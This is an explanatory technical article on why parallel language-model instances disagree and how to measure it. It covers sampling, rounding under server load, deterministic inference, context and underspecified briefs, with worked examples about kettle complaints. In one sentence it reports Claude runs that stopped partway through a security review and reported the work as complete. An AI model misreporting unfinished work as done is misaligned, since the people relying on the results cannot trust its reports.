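# Consistency of decisions across parallel language-model instances

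## Parallel instances and what it means for them to agree

Consistency of decisions across parallel language-model instances is the degree to which separate runs of a language model give the same verdict on the same or nearly identical cases. It matters in practice when a job is too large for one run, such as reading a thousand complaints or reviewing a few hundred contracts, and someone divides it among several. The person who ordered the work receives one set of results that looks as if a single reader produced it.

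A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. An *instance* is one run of that program, with its own context. Instances of the same model have no access to each other's context or output unless someone builds a way to share them.

### What an instance has to go on

The *context* is everything an instance can refer to while it writes its answer: the instructions, the documents, any earlier messages and search results, and the answer itself as it grows. People usually compare it to working memory. *Context windows*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's Claude models, also makes this comparison and contrasts the context with the much larger body of text used to train the model. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic's recent models accept up to a million.

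A thousand complaints of 150 words each come to roughly 200,000 tokens, which would fit in one context window, since the usual limit is about a million (Willison, 2026). People split such jobs anyway, largely because quality drops before the window is full. Accuracy and recall decline as the context fills, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000 tokens. Long jobs also go unfinished. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes runs of Claude that stop partway and report the work as done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Parallel work is also faster, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists this among the main reasons for running many instances at once.

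According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a job split across several instances typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one instance needs for an equivalent task. It also reports that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-instance systems before they found that better instructions to a single instance worked as well.

One instance can also handle several items. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, gave eight commercial models 3,962 tweets that people had already labelled, and varied the number of tweets per prompt from 1 to 1,000. With 100 tweets in a prompt, six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. The researchers leave open whether the result holds for longer documents, but fifty brief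 complaints per instance seems reasonable.

### How the work is divided

An *orchestrator* is the program or model that splits a task, briefs the instances and combines their results. A *worker* is an instance that handles one part of the divided task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research product in which the orchestrator is itself a model. This model plans the search, starts several workers that look into different aspects at the same time, and compiles an answer from their results. In other systems, an ordinary script splits the task and a model only merges the results at the end.

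Consistency depends heavily on the information each worker starts with. In Anthropic's toolkit for building such systems, a worker usually starts with a fresh context. The orchestrator passes it only the text of a brief, not the conversation with the user, and gets back only the worker's final message. Some workers can message each other, and a worker can also start with a copy of the whole conversation. But if a user spends twenty minutes explaining the company's concerns to the orchestrator, a worker with a fresh context receives only what the orchestrator includes in the brief.

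Briefs for parallel instances tend to omit details. Anthropic's engineers at first let their orchestrator write short briefs, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One instance then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

### Twenty workers and a thousand complaints

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances has 1,000 customer complaints and wants to know what is in them. An orchestrator gives 50 complaints to each of 20 workers, all instances of the same model, and asks them to summarise the complaints and flag the serious ones. A final instance merges the 20 summaries into one and adds up the flags.

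Worker 3 has complaints 101 to 150. In complaint 112, a customer writes that the handle of her kettle came off while she was pouring. Hot water went over the counter, nobody was hurt, and she wants a refund. Worker 18 has complaints 851 to 900. In complaint 871, a customer writes that the handle of the same kettle model broke while he was pouring. The water missed him and soaked the worktop, and he also wants a refund. Worker 3 flags 112 because boiling water could have scalded someone. Worker 18 doesn't flag 871 because nobody was hurt and a refund settles the complaint.

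Both workers read their complaint properly, but they differ because nobody told them what "serious" means. An instance's *verdict* is its decision on one item, here to flag or not to flag. A *borderline case* is an item on which the instructions and the evidence leave more than one verdict reasonable. The two kettles are borderline cases under this brief, but a complaint about a customer in hospital would not be. A *convention* is a rule that fixes a choice the task leaves open. If the convention were "A complaint is serious if the product injured someone, or could have injured someone in normal use", both workers should flag their complaint. If it were "A complaint is serious only if the product injured someone", neither should. Either convention would end the disagreement, but the company may care very much which one it adopts.

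Commercial tools already support this kind of job. *Subagents*, a guide to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes an experimental function that takes a table, starts one worker per row, waits for all of them and writes the combined results into a new table. The user can require every worker to answer in a fixed form. In OpenAI's example, each worker reviews one component of a program and must fill in a field named "risk", but the sample brief doesn't define a risk or explain how to grade one. The shared form makes the answers look comparable even if the workers judge risk by different standards.

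Verdicts differ fairly often, though the rate depends on the task. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a pipeline searched AI-written code for vulnerabilities, with ten runs per prompt for each of four Claude models. Runs of the same model gave their most common verdict about 81% of the time, and on average all ten agreed for only about 8 of the 26 prompts.

### Repeatability, like treatment and correctness

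When people ask whether the workers "agree", they can mean three different things.

- Repeatability: an instance with the same input returns the same verdict. The input is the whole context, so the test is to rerun worker 3 with the same brief and the same fifty complaints and see whether it flags 112 again.
- Like treatment: cases that differ in no way that matters get the same verdict, whichever worker they fall to.
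- Correctness: the verdict is the one that people with the authority or knowledge to decide have settled on. Say the company's safety officer has ruled that both kettle complaints are serious.

A system can give the same answers every time it is rerun and still treat similar cases differently. Worker 3 might flag case 112 in all ten reruns, while worker 18 passes over case 871 in all ten. Someone who tested the system by rerunning it would find it perfectly stable, even though the two customers got different answers every time.

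*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether models make the same decision about an item when it appears in different batches. Five small open models judged 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Each model always chose its most probable next token, which removes nearly all chance from a rerun. Putting the same items into new batches changed 11 to 22% of a model's decisions when it looked for harmful comments or graded short school answers. Renaming the items' keys or rewording the instruction changed far fewer. One pupil's correct answer got full marks when the model saw it alone, "partial" in two batches and full marks in a third, with a high stated probability each time. Four somewhat larger models changed 6 to 15% of their decisions. All of these models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those.

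In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1, answering without a reasoning step, gave the same verdict on both wordings of all ten scenarios that tested paraphrase. Ten other scenarios each had three versions that differed only in a person's demographic details, and the model's verdict differed between versions in three of them. With reasoning switched on, it differed in one. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can give the same verdict when a scenario is reworded and still change its verdict when only demographic details change.

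The reverse also happens. If complaints 112 and 871 are in the same pile, one worker reads both. It might flag both on Monday and neither on Tuesday, with identical input. Within each run the worker treats both customers equally, but the company's count of flagged complaints changes from one day to the next.

A system can have both properties and be wrong. If all twenty workers take "serious" to mean that somebody was injured, they will leave both kettles unflagged in every run, and the safety officer will never hear about the handles. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested two systems on legal contracts, asking each 30 questions twelve times under varying conditions. One system gave the same answer every time on 24 questions, and three of those answers were wrong. The other did so on 25, and four were wrong. Harder material makes this worse. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*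 (2026) examined whether agents, meaning models that carry out a task in several steps, took the same steps when they repeated a task. Consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but on the 36 hardest questions, 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a question ended in a wrong answer.

Correctness, unlike repeatability and like treatment, can be judged one verdict at a time. Worker 3's flag on complaint 112 is right even if worker 18 misses complaint 871 or a rerun would drop the flag. If every worker were correct on every complaint in every run, repeatability and like treatment would follow, since like cases have the same right answer. Real systems make errors, and average accuracy can hide changes in which verdicts are wrong. If five of ten borderline verdicts are right on Monday and the other five are right on Tuesday, accuracy is 50% on both days, although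 every verdict has changed. Xie and Alanwar's measure of agreement with human labels differed by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1 between single items and batches, while up to a fifth of the decisions depended on the batch. Pipal and colleagues' finding that batches of 100 are safe concerns the share of tweets a model labels correctly; they did not measure whether a given tweet keeps its label from one batch to another.

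Correctness also requires somebody to have settled the answer. Before the safety officer rules, complaint 112 has no correct verdict, even if a model gives the same one every time. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put clinical decisions to twelve models ten times each. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, but the physicians who judged the cases were deeply divided. Somebody who saw only a model's ten identical answers would have no reason to suspect that the question was open. Rewording a question may expose more than rerunning it does. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models sorted conditions by whether an automated checker could verify them. Their labels were much less stable for borderline conditions than for clear ones, at least under some rewordings that kept the meaning.

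### Where agreement matters and where it gets in the way

Consistency matters most when someone adds up the verdicts. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 complaints are serious on any reading and another 100 resemble the kettle cases. Workers with a strict reading would report 30 serious complaints, and workers with a loose one would report 130. A mixed group would report a number in between, which would depend on how its workers read the complaints rather than on the appliances.

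The harm from differences between workers can be harder to see in a comparison. If the orchestrator assigned the complaints at random, these differences are spread across all the company's branches and partly even out. But if worker 3 received every complaint from Leeds and worker 18 every complaint from Bristol, Leeds will look more dangerous than Bristol, and a reader of the merged report can't tell whether the branches or the workers caused the difference.

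When the decisions are about people, inconsistent ones are unfair to those who lose out, even if the totals are right. One of Anthropic's sample requests asks the model to rank 80 job applicants' résumés and has it interview the user for a scoring guide, which is a convention written down before the ranking starts.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes open-ended work such as summarising or creative writing, where variation can be acceptable or even welcome, from decisions with serious consequences, where rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer. By that standard, the twenty workers may word their summaries differently, but their flags should be consistent.

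For some jobs, agreement between instances is a defect. Twenty instances that all suggest the same product name or miss the same programming error are no more useful than one. Epoch AI says it helps to have several instances try different strategies on hard problems whose steps can't be predicted. To find the cause of a fault, Anthropic suggests giving each instance separate evidence (one the logs, another the files, another the data) so that they arrive at rival explanations, which other instances then try to refute. Even in these jobs, the variety should come from generating candidates, and the choice between them should follow a single standard. The kettle company, for example, might reasonably want twenty different theories about why the handles break but one rule for which complaints to flag.

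## Why instances reach different decisions

Two instances can reach different decisions because of random draws while the model writes, rounding in the arithmetic behind each word, differences between their contexts, or choices that the instructions leave open. It makes sense to test for these causes in that order. Random draws and rounding can change an instance's answer even when the input stays the same, so sending the same input twice can reveal them. Testing the effect of context requires changing the input. Open choices are the hardest to spot because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

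### Sampling

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*, and adds it to the context.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with high scores. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

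$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If "serious" and "minor" are the only candidates for the next token and "serious" scores higher by 1, its probability is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time.

Early draws often have the largest effect, because the model computes every later token with the earlier ones in its context. Worker 3 might begin its assessment of complaint 112 with "Boiling water" or with "Nobody was hurt", and the sentences that follow tend to build on that opening. Suppose 60% of runs open with the boiling water, and 95% of those end in a flag. The other 40% open with the lack of injury, and 10% of those end in a flag. Over many runs, the worker flags the complaint 61% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10). But in any single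 run, the probability of a flag just before the verdict is either 0.95 or 0.10, so the worker looks fairly sure whichever verdict it gives, and only reruns show how uncertain the verdict was at the start.

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but it doesn't necessarily produce the verdict that most sampled runs would reach. Suppose an instance is deciding whether to flag a complaint. The most likely opening of its response has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to a flag, while two other openings, with probabilities of 0.3 each, never do. At temperature zero the instance flags the complaint every time, although 60% of sampled runs would not.

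Another way to repeat the draws is to fix the *seed*, the starting value from which a computer generates a series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same series, so if the scores are also unchanged, an instance draws the same tokens again even at a temperature well above zero. Giving all twenty workers the same seed doesn't make them agree, though, because each reads a different complaint and so applies the series to different probabilities.

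Some commercial models don't let the user choose the temperature. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared several models that grade texts against a rubric (a list of criteria). They ran their language models at temperature zero, except for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose temperature is fixed at 1.0. When Luna made the same 82 judgments twice, the two runs agreed on 71 (87%). Most of these judgments placed a text on a scale of three to five levels, which leaves more room to differ than a choice between flagging and not flagging.

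The researchers bypassed their software's cache for Luna's second run. A cache stores earlier answers and returns them when a request is repeated, so a repeat test with the cache on can show perfect agreement even though the model ran only once.

### Rounding and server load

An instance at temperature zero should always give exactly the same output for the same input, but on most servers it doesn't. Later work builds on the explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab.

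Differences between instances start with rounding. A computer stores a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab summed one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

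According to the post, the timing of calculations on a graphics chip does not explain why a server would add the same numbers in a different order the second time. The popular explanation is that the chip does thousands of calculations side by side and adds up the results in the order they finish, which would make the total vary by chance. But the calculations that produce a model's next token don't depend on which part finishes first, and a chip that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times returned exactly the same result each time.

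The order of the additions depends on other people's requests. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. Unlike a batch of complaints inside one prompt, these requests may come from unrelated users, and no text passes between them. Batches are larger when the server is busy. The small programs that do the additions, called *kernels*, divide long sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip occupied. So the chip may add worker 3's numbers in one order when the server is busy and in another when it is quiet.

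The resulting score differences are tiny and usually have no effect. They matter when the top two tokens have almost the same score, because the differences can then change which token ranks first. After that, the two runs have different contexts, and their outputs can diverge further.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

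Two instances can describe Feynman's birthplace in different words and both be right. A pipeline that extracts verdicts is affected only when the answer itself changes, which happens less often. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got a different answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. The rate may not be the same for complaints that a model could reasonably judge either way, because a mathematics problem has one right answer. Models that act as judges also change some verdicts at temperature zero.

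Besides batch size, the order can depend on whether the server processes a long prompt in pieces and whether it reuses saved work from an earlier request with the same opening. The twenty workers all start with the same brief, so the server might compute the brief once for worker 1 and reuse the result for the others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh and reused computations on two small open models. Under standard settings, the scores matched to the last digit in only 2 to 4 of 14 comparisons.

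#### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The 2025 post's remedy is to write *batch-invariant* kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In one of the operations, for example, an ordinary kernel might divide a sum over 1,000 stored values into four parts of 250 under one load and two parts of 500 under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the part size at 256, which always gives three full parts and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

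Making the output repeatable slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model on 1,000 short answers. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and one with an improved kernel took 42.

The two main open-source programs for running language models on a server, vLLM and SGLang, now both offer *deterministic inference*, a mode designed to return the same output for the same input. SGLang adopted the idea within the month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). One option turns the mode on, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says it also works at temperatures above zero. vLLM's version is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. The page lists the hardware and models the developers have tested, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open models.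 It also gives an example request at temperature 0.7 whose output repeats because the user has fixed the seed.

These modes don't always make results repeatable. Qin and colleagues tested both programs' deterministic modes in four configurations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison, and the fourth failed nearly all comparisons between scores for text the model had just written and scores for the same text supplied as a prompt. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. The test compared scores bit for bit, not verdicts, so a failure means that a verdict could change, though most such differences probably wouldn't change it. *Vosti* is a new server program with a mathematical proof that its results are repeatable under certain assumptions, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

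Deterministic modes also remain slow. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of text a server produces by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch to use the slow kernels and cut output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. The slowdown may not last, though. Xin and colleagues built a system that keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the settings the server uses to choose among them, and it takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token.

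All of this helps people who run a model on their own server. Someone who calls a commercial model over the internet can't switch on the provider's deterministic mode, if there is one, and may not reach the same machine twice. Different hardware or software can also round numbers differently. Rao and Callison-Burch sent their requests for DeepSeek's model through a forwarding service, which spread them over 11 companies. Most of the model names they used didn't specify a fixed version, so the provider could have replaced the model between runs.

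### Differences in context

Worker 3 and worker 18 had different inputs. Even if sampling and rounding had no effect, they would have read complaints 112 and 871 in different contexts.

The order in which instances receive material can change their decisions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each model picked the better of two responses to a question, then picked again with the responses in the opposite order. Swapping the responses changed 7.7 to 12.9% of the verdicts of the strongest models and 38.6% of those of Kev-4B, a small model. When Subramanian sent 50 requests again unchanged, five of the commercially hosted models gave the same verdict on 96 to 100% of them. The repeat test was small, but for these models the order of the responses seems to matter more than anything that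 varies between identical requests. The size of the effect may differ when the material is a pile of fifty complaints instead of two answers.

Neighbouring items also affect decisions. In the clearest example, Xie and Alanwar's small models changed up to a fifth of their decisions when the same items appeared in new batches. One possible reason is that models compare items with each other. A broken handle that injured no one may look more serious after three complaints about late deliveries than after three about burns. The worker's earlier verdicts are also part of its context. If worker 18 has already passed over two near misses, passing over a third would be consistent with them.

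Giving each item its own instance prevents neighbouring items from influencing the decision, but it costs more. Rao and Callison-Burch had their language models judge a text on one criterion at a time and, in separate runs, on the whole rubric at once. Separate judgments cost about 1.8 times as much with both Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They still treated the separate judgments as their main results, because earlier research suggests that a judgment on one criterion can influence the next. Their comparison covered several criteria for one text. Splitting up short complaints could cost relatively more if the brief is long, because every instance has to read it.

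The brief may differ between workers. If the orchestrator is a model that writes twenty briefs, it might tell one worker to find "serious complaints", another to find "complaints that need urgent attention" and a third to find "safety problems". Xie and Alanwar's rewordings changed comparatively few decisions, but they kept the meaning, whereas an urgent complaint isn't necessarily about safety. A customer whose wedding present hasn't arrived by Friday has an urgent complaint, and a loose handle on a kettle that nobody has used yet is a safety problem that can wait a day.

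### Choices that the brief leaves open

Even if all twenty workers receive an identical brief and each reads one complaint at a time, they may disagree about the kettles, because nothing in the context defines "serious" and each instance has to decide what it means while writing. A brief usually leaves open more of these choices than its writer expects, for example whether a complaint about a delivery driver counts as a complaint about the product, or whether a customer who writes twice has made one complaint or two.

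An open choice leaves the verdict so close that a random draw, a rounding difference or a neighbouring complaint can change it. Instances can therefore disagree, although they could all happen to settle the choice the same way. The same factors are much less likely to change the verdict on a complaint about a customer in hospital.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an instance flags an item with probability $p$, and two runs are independent of each other. The chance that the first run flags the item and the second doesn't is $p(1-p)$. The chance of the reverse is $(1-p)p$. The two runs therefore disagree with probability

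$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

| Probability of a flag | Probability that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

The result is the same if $p$ is the probability of not flagging. Disagreement rises quickly as $p$ moves away from 0 or 1 and levels off near 0.5, so a case with $p = 0.6$ produces almost as much disagreement as one with $p = 0.5$.

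Suppose that 900 of the company's 1,000 complaints are clear, and an instance gives each of them its usual verdict with probability 0.99. The other 100 are borderline, and there the probability is 0.6. Two runs of the whole job would differ on about 18 of the clear complaints (900 × 0.0198) and 48 of the borderline ones (100 × 0.48). That makes 66 complaints, or 6.6% of the total, and 73% of them are borderline.

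Effort is probably better spent on the borderline cases. If the company settled them so that they too reached 0.99, only about 20 disagreements would remain, compared with 48 if it made the clear cases perfectly stable.

Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, as one of their judges. They ran it five times over 819 judgments of whether a student's chemistry answer met a particular criterion. Jev's probabilities shifted a little between runs in well over half of the judgments, although every request went to the same version of the model. Only about 3% of the verdicts ever changed (2.9% or 3.3%, depending on how the researchers phrased the question), all of them in judgments where Jev's average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

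This supports the claim that disagreement is concentrated in borderline cases, but it doesn't test the formula, because Jev's software doesn't draw verdicts at random. In the yes-or-no version, it answers yes whenever the probability is at least 0.5, so if Jev returned 0.53 five times, the verdict would be yes five times. The verdict changes only when a small shift moves the probability across 0.5. In the formula, $p$ is how often an instance returns a verdict. For a language model that reasons before it answers, $p$ can only be estimated by running the model repeatedly.

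In the same study, several models may have filled a gap in their instructions in the same way. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average marks than the human markers. The difference was largest for essays by learners of English, where people gave one of the top two marks in 36% of judgments and none of these models did so in more than about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the people may have followed conventions that the models' instructions didn't state. They call the idea exploratory, and one result counts against it. A decision model from Perplexity received the same instructions and, in one of its settings, matched the essay marks about as often as the human markers matched each other. The comparison is between models and people, so it can't show that missing conventions make two runs of one model differ. It does suggest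 that agreement between instances doesn't prove that their instructions were complete.

A verdict may be unstable because the item is hard for the model, rather than because a convention is missing. For example, a complaint may run to four pages and mention the injury in a footnote. Two people from the safety team can help distinguish these causes by reading the complaint. If they agree right away, the brief is probably clear enough and the item is hard for the model. If they argue about what "serious" means, the company needs a rule.

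### Identical inputs and like cases

Deterministic inference removes sampling and rounding differences, but it wouldn't necessarily solve the kettle problem. Qin and colleagues define an inference system as deterministic if, under one fixed configuration, requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws produce bit-for-bit identical scores. Complaints 112 and 871 are different prompts, so this definition doesn't guarantee that they will be treated alike.

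Deterministic inference can even make unequal treatment more likely. Suppose that, in their respective contexts, worker 3 flags complaint 112 with probability 0.9 and worker 18 flags complaint 871 with probability 0.2. With sampling, the two customers get different verdicts in 74% of runs (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Assume for simplicity that the verdict is the first token each worker writes. At temperature zero with repeatable arithmetic, worker 3 then always flags its complaint and worker 18 never does, so the customers get different verdicts every time.

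If both probabilities had been 0.6, setting the temperature to zero would have helped. Sampling would have led to different decisions for the two customers in 48% of runs, while at temperature zero both workers would have flagged. Because this setting doesn't change the underlying probabilities, it gives similar cases the same decision only if their probabilities are already on the same side of 0.5.

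Deterministic inference is useful when a customer disputes a verdict and the company wants to reproduce exactly what happened. But during testing, it removes the variation between runs that would have shown which cases are borderline.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the company notices that worker 3 flagged complaint 112 but worker 18 didn't flag complaint 871. To find out why, it needs the temperature, the exact model version, and each worker's complete input, with the complaints in their original order. It can then work through four steps.

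1. Rerun both inputs unchanged, perhaps ten times each, with the original temperature and any cache switched off. If either verdict varies, go on to step 2. If both hold steady, go to step 3. Ten identical verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, since a worker that flags a complaint with probability 0.9 will flag it ten times in a row in about 35% of such tests.

2. Set the temperature to zero, if the model allows it, and rerun. If the variation stops, sampling was responsible. If it continues, the likely causes are rounding or a change of model version or provider. A company with its own server can switch on the deterministic mode to check for rounding. A customer of a commercial provider can't, and has to treat the remaining variation as noise. In either case step 4 is still worth doing, because noise mostly changes verdicts that were already close.

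3. Put complaint 871 in the place of complaint 112 in worker 3's input and leave everything else alone. If worker 3 now flags it, worker 18's surroundings probably made the difference, and the company can change the brief, the neighbours and the position one at a time to see which. If worker 3 doesn't flag it either, the model is responding to something in the two complaints themselves. Perhaps it matters that the water "missed him" in one and "went over the counter" in the other. Someone at the company then has to decide whether that should count.

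4. Add the rule that seems to be missing, such as the convention that counts possible injuries as serious, and rerun both original inputs several times. If both workers now flag their complaint reliably, the brief had left the choice open. If the verdicts still vary under a rule that two people can apply without trouble, the case is probably hard for the model, and a longer rule may not help.

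## Measuring disagreement between instances

Rerunning two workers can explain one pair of kettle complaints, but the company also needs to know how often workers disagree across the whole job. The merged report can't show this because it has only one worker's verdict on each complaint. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks scored by a language model, points out that noise can't be computed from a single run, so its experiments use three.

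### Setting up the test

The test should use the same brief, model, settings and batch size as the real job. If instances will read 50 complaints at a time, the test should also give them 50 at a time. The small models Xie and Alanwar tested gave a different decision on 11 to 20% of comments and school answers when they judged them in a batch instead of alone. Even the majority decision from fifteen random batches differed from the single-item decision on 8 to 18% of them. Batching therefore shifts decisions as well as adding noise, so a test on single complaints may not predict decisions made in batches.

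The sample has to include enough borderline cases to learn from. If 100 of the company's 1,000 complaints are borderline, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten. When each instance reads only one complaint, the company can ask its safety team to pick 50 borderline and 50 clear complaints, then weight the results by how common each kind is in the job. Without the weighting, the disagreement rates from the earlier example, 48% for borderline complaints and 2% for clear ones, would average 25%, far above the 6.6% for the whole job. Picking complaints this way is riskier when each instance reads a pile, because a pile that is half borderline is an unusual context. It's safer to rerun whole piles from the real job, and ten of them should contain about 50 borderline complaints.

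The company could also run the job twice and pick the complaints that got different verdicts. It should then leave those two runs out of the results, since it used their disagreement to choose the complaints.

Each run needs a new instance with nothing from earlier runs in its context, and the response cache has to be off. If the provider doesn't allow the cache to be turned off, adding a meaningless unique string to each prompt should stop it from returning an old answer, although this also changes the input slightly.

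A program must be able to read every verdict. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked for verdicts in free text and lost about 24% of one model's verdicts because its answers hit the length limit first. For the main experiment, Ayyagari required a fixed form with one field for the explanation and one for the verdict, and at least 99.8% of the verdicts were usable. An unreadable verdict should count as missing, because counting it as "do not flag" would make a formatting fault look like a disagreement about the complaint.

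Every raw answer is also worth keeping, with its date and the model version. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models and found that switching between two equally defensible ways of merging repeated measurements changed the results for four of them. Within ten weeks, four of the eight were no longer available, so nobody could repeat the study as designed.

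### Flip rate, wavering and entropy

Suppose ten runs judge complaint 112, and seven flag it while three don't. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Each of the seven flags differs from each of the three other verdicts, so 21 of the 45 pairs differ, or 47%. In general, if $a$ of $R$ runs flag an item, the share of differing pairs is

$$\frac{a(R-a)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

The *flip rate* of a test is this share averaged over all items. It measures how much the results would change if the company ran the job again.

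| Split of ten runs | Differing pairs (of 45) | Flip rate of the item | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 9 | 20% | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | 16 | 36% | 0.72 |
| 7 to 3 | 21 | 47% | 0.88 |
| 6 to 4 | 24 | 53% | 0.97 |
| 5 to 5 | 25 | 56% | 1.00 |

If ten runs split evenly between two answers, 56% of the pairs of runs disagree. This is higher than the 50% chance that two independent runs disagree when both answers are equally likely. Ten such runs often split 6 to 4 or 7 to 3 instead, which produces fewer disagreeing pairs, so the average over many tests is 50%.

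Not all papers define flip rate the same way. Xie and Alanwar define it as the share of items for which the decision differs between two conditions, such as two ways of batching. With only two runs per item, the two definitions give the same number.

A flip rate of 5% could mean that decisions vary slightly on nearly every complaint or that they are close to a coin toss on a tenth of them. To distinguish these cases, Ayyagari also reports the share of items on which at least one run differs from the others, and the flip rate among those items. The overall flip rate is the product of the two. If runs disagree on 12 of 100 complaints and the flip rate among those 12 is 40%, the overall rate is 4.8%. The company can use the share to see how many complaints may need a person's attention or a clearer rule, and the flip rate among them to see whether a run only occasionally differs or the runs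 are more evenly split.

*Entropy* measures how widely the verdicts on one item spread over the available options. If $p_k$ is the share of runs that return verdict $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two possible verdicts, entropy ranks items in the same order as the flip rate, so the company needs only one of them. Entropy is more useful when workers choose among several categories, because it rises as the runs spread over more of them. A complaint that splits evenly between two categories has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that splits evenly among four has 2 bits. This difference can help the company find a rule with several plausible readings. Entropy estimated from a few runs tends to be too low, because the rarer verdicts may not have appeared.

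### Agreement beyond chance

In most review jobs the usual verdict is "do not flag", so two workers who rarely flag anything can agree on nearly every item. Suppose two workers read the same 1,000 complaints. Both flag the same 20, and each flags another 15 that the other does not. They agree on 970 complaints, or 97%.

That sounds excellent, but each worker flags only 3.5% of the complaints. If they had scattered their flags at random, they would have agreed on 93.2% anyway (0.035² + 0.965²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

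$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.970 - 0.932}{1 - 0.932} = 0.56$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Here the two workers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. At least one worker flagged 50 complaints, but both flagged only 20 of them, so whether the other 30 are flagged depends on which worker reads them.

Kappa depends heavily on how common flags are. With a flip rate of 5% between two runs, kappa is about 0.90 if each run flags half of the items but only 0.14 if each flags 3%. A kappa from a sample full of borderline cases therefore doesn't apply to the whole job. Ayyagari prefers flip rates because kappa and similar averages can hide unstable close calls among many stable items. For a pipeline with rare flags, it seems best to report kappa, the flip rate and the share of items flagged.

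Cohen's kappa compares two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of them, allows for missing verdicts, and can treat a disagreement between grades 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the example, the two workers disagree on 3% of complaints. Of their 2,000 verdicts, 70 are flags, so two verdicts drawn at random differ 6.76% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.03/0.0676, or 0.56, the same as kappa. Fleiss' kappa is another option for many runs with a simple choice of categories. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) uses it with percent agreement to measure how stable a model's verdicts are.

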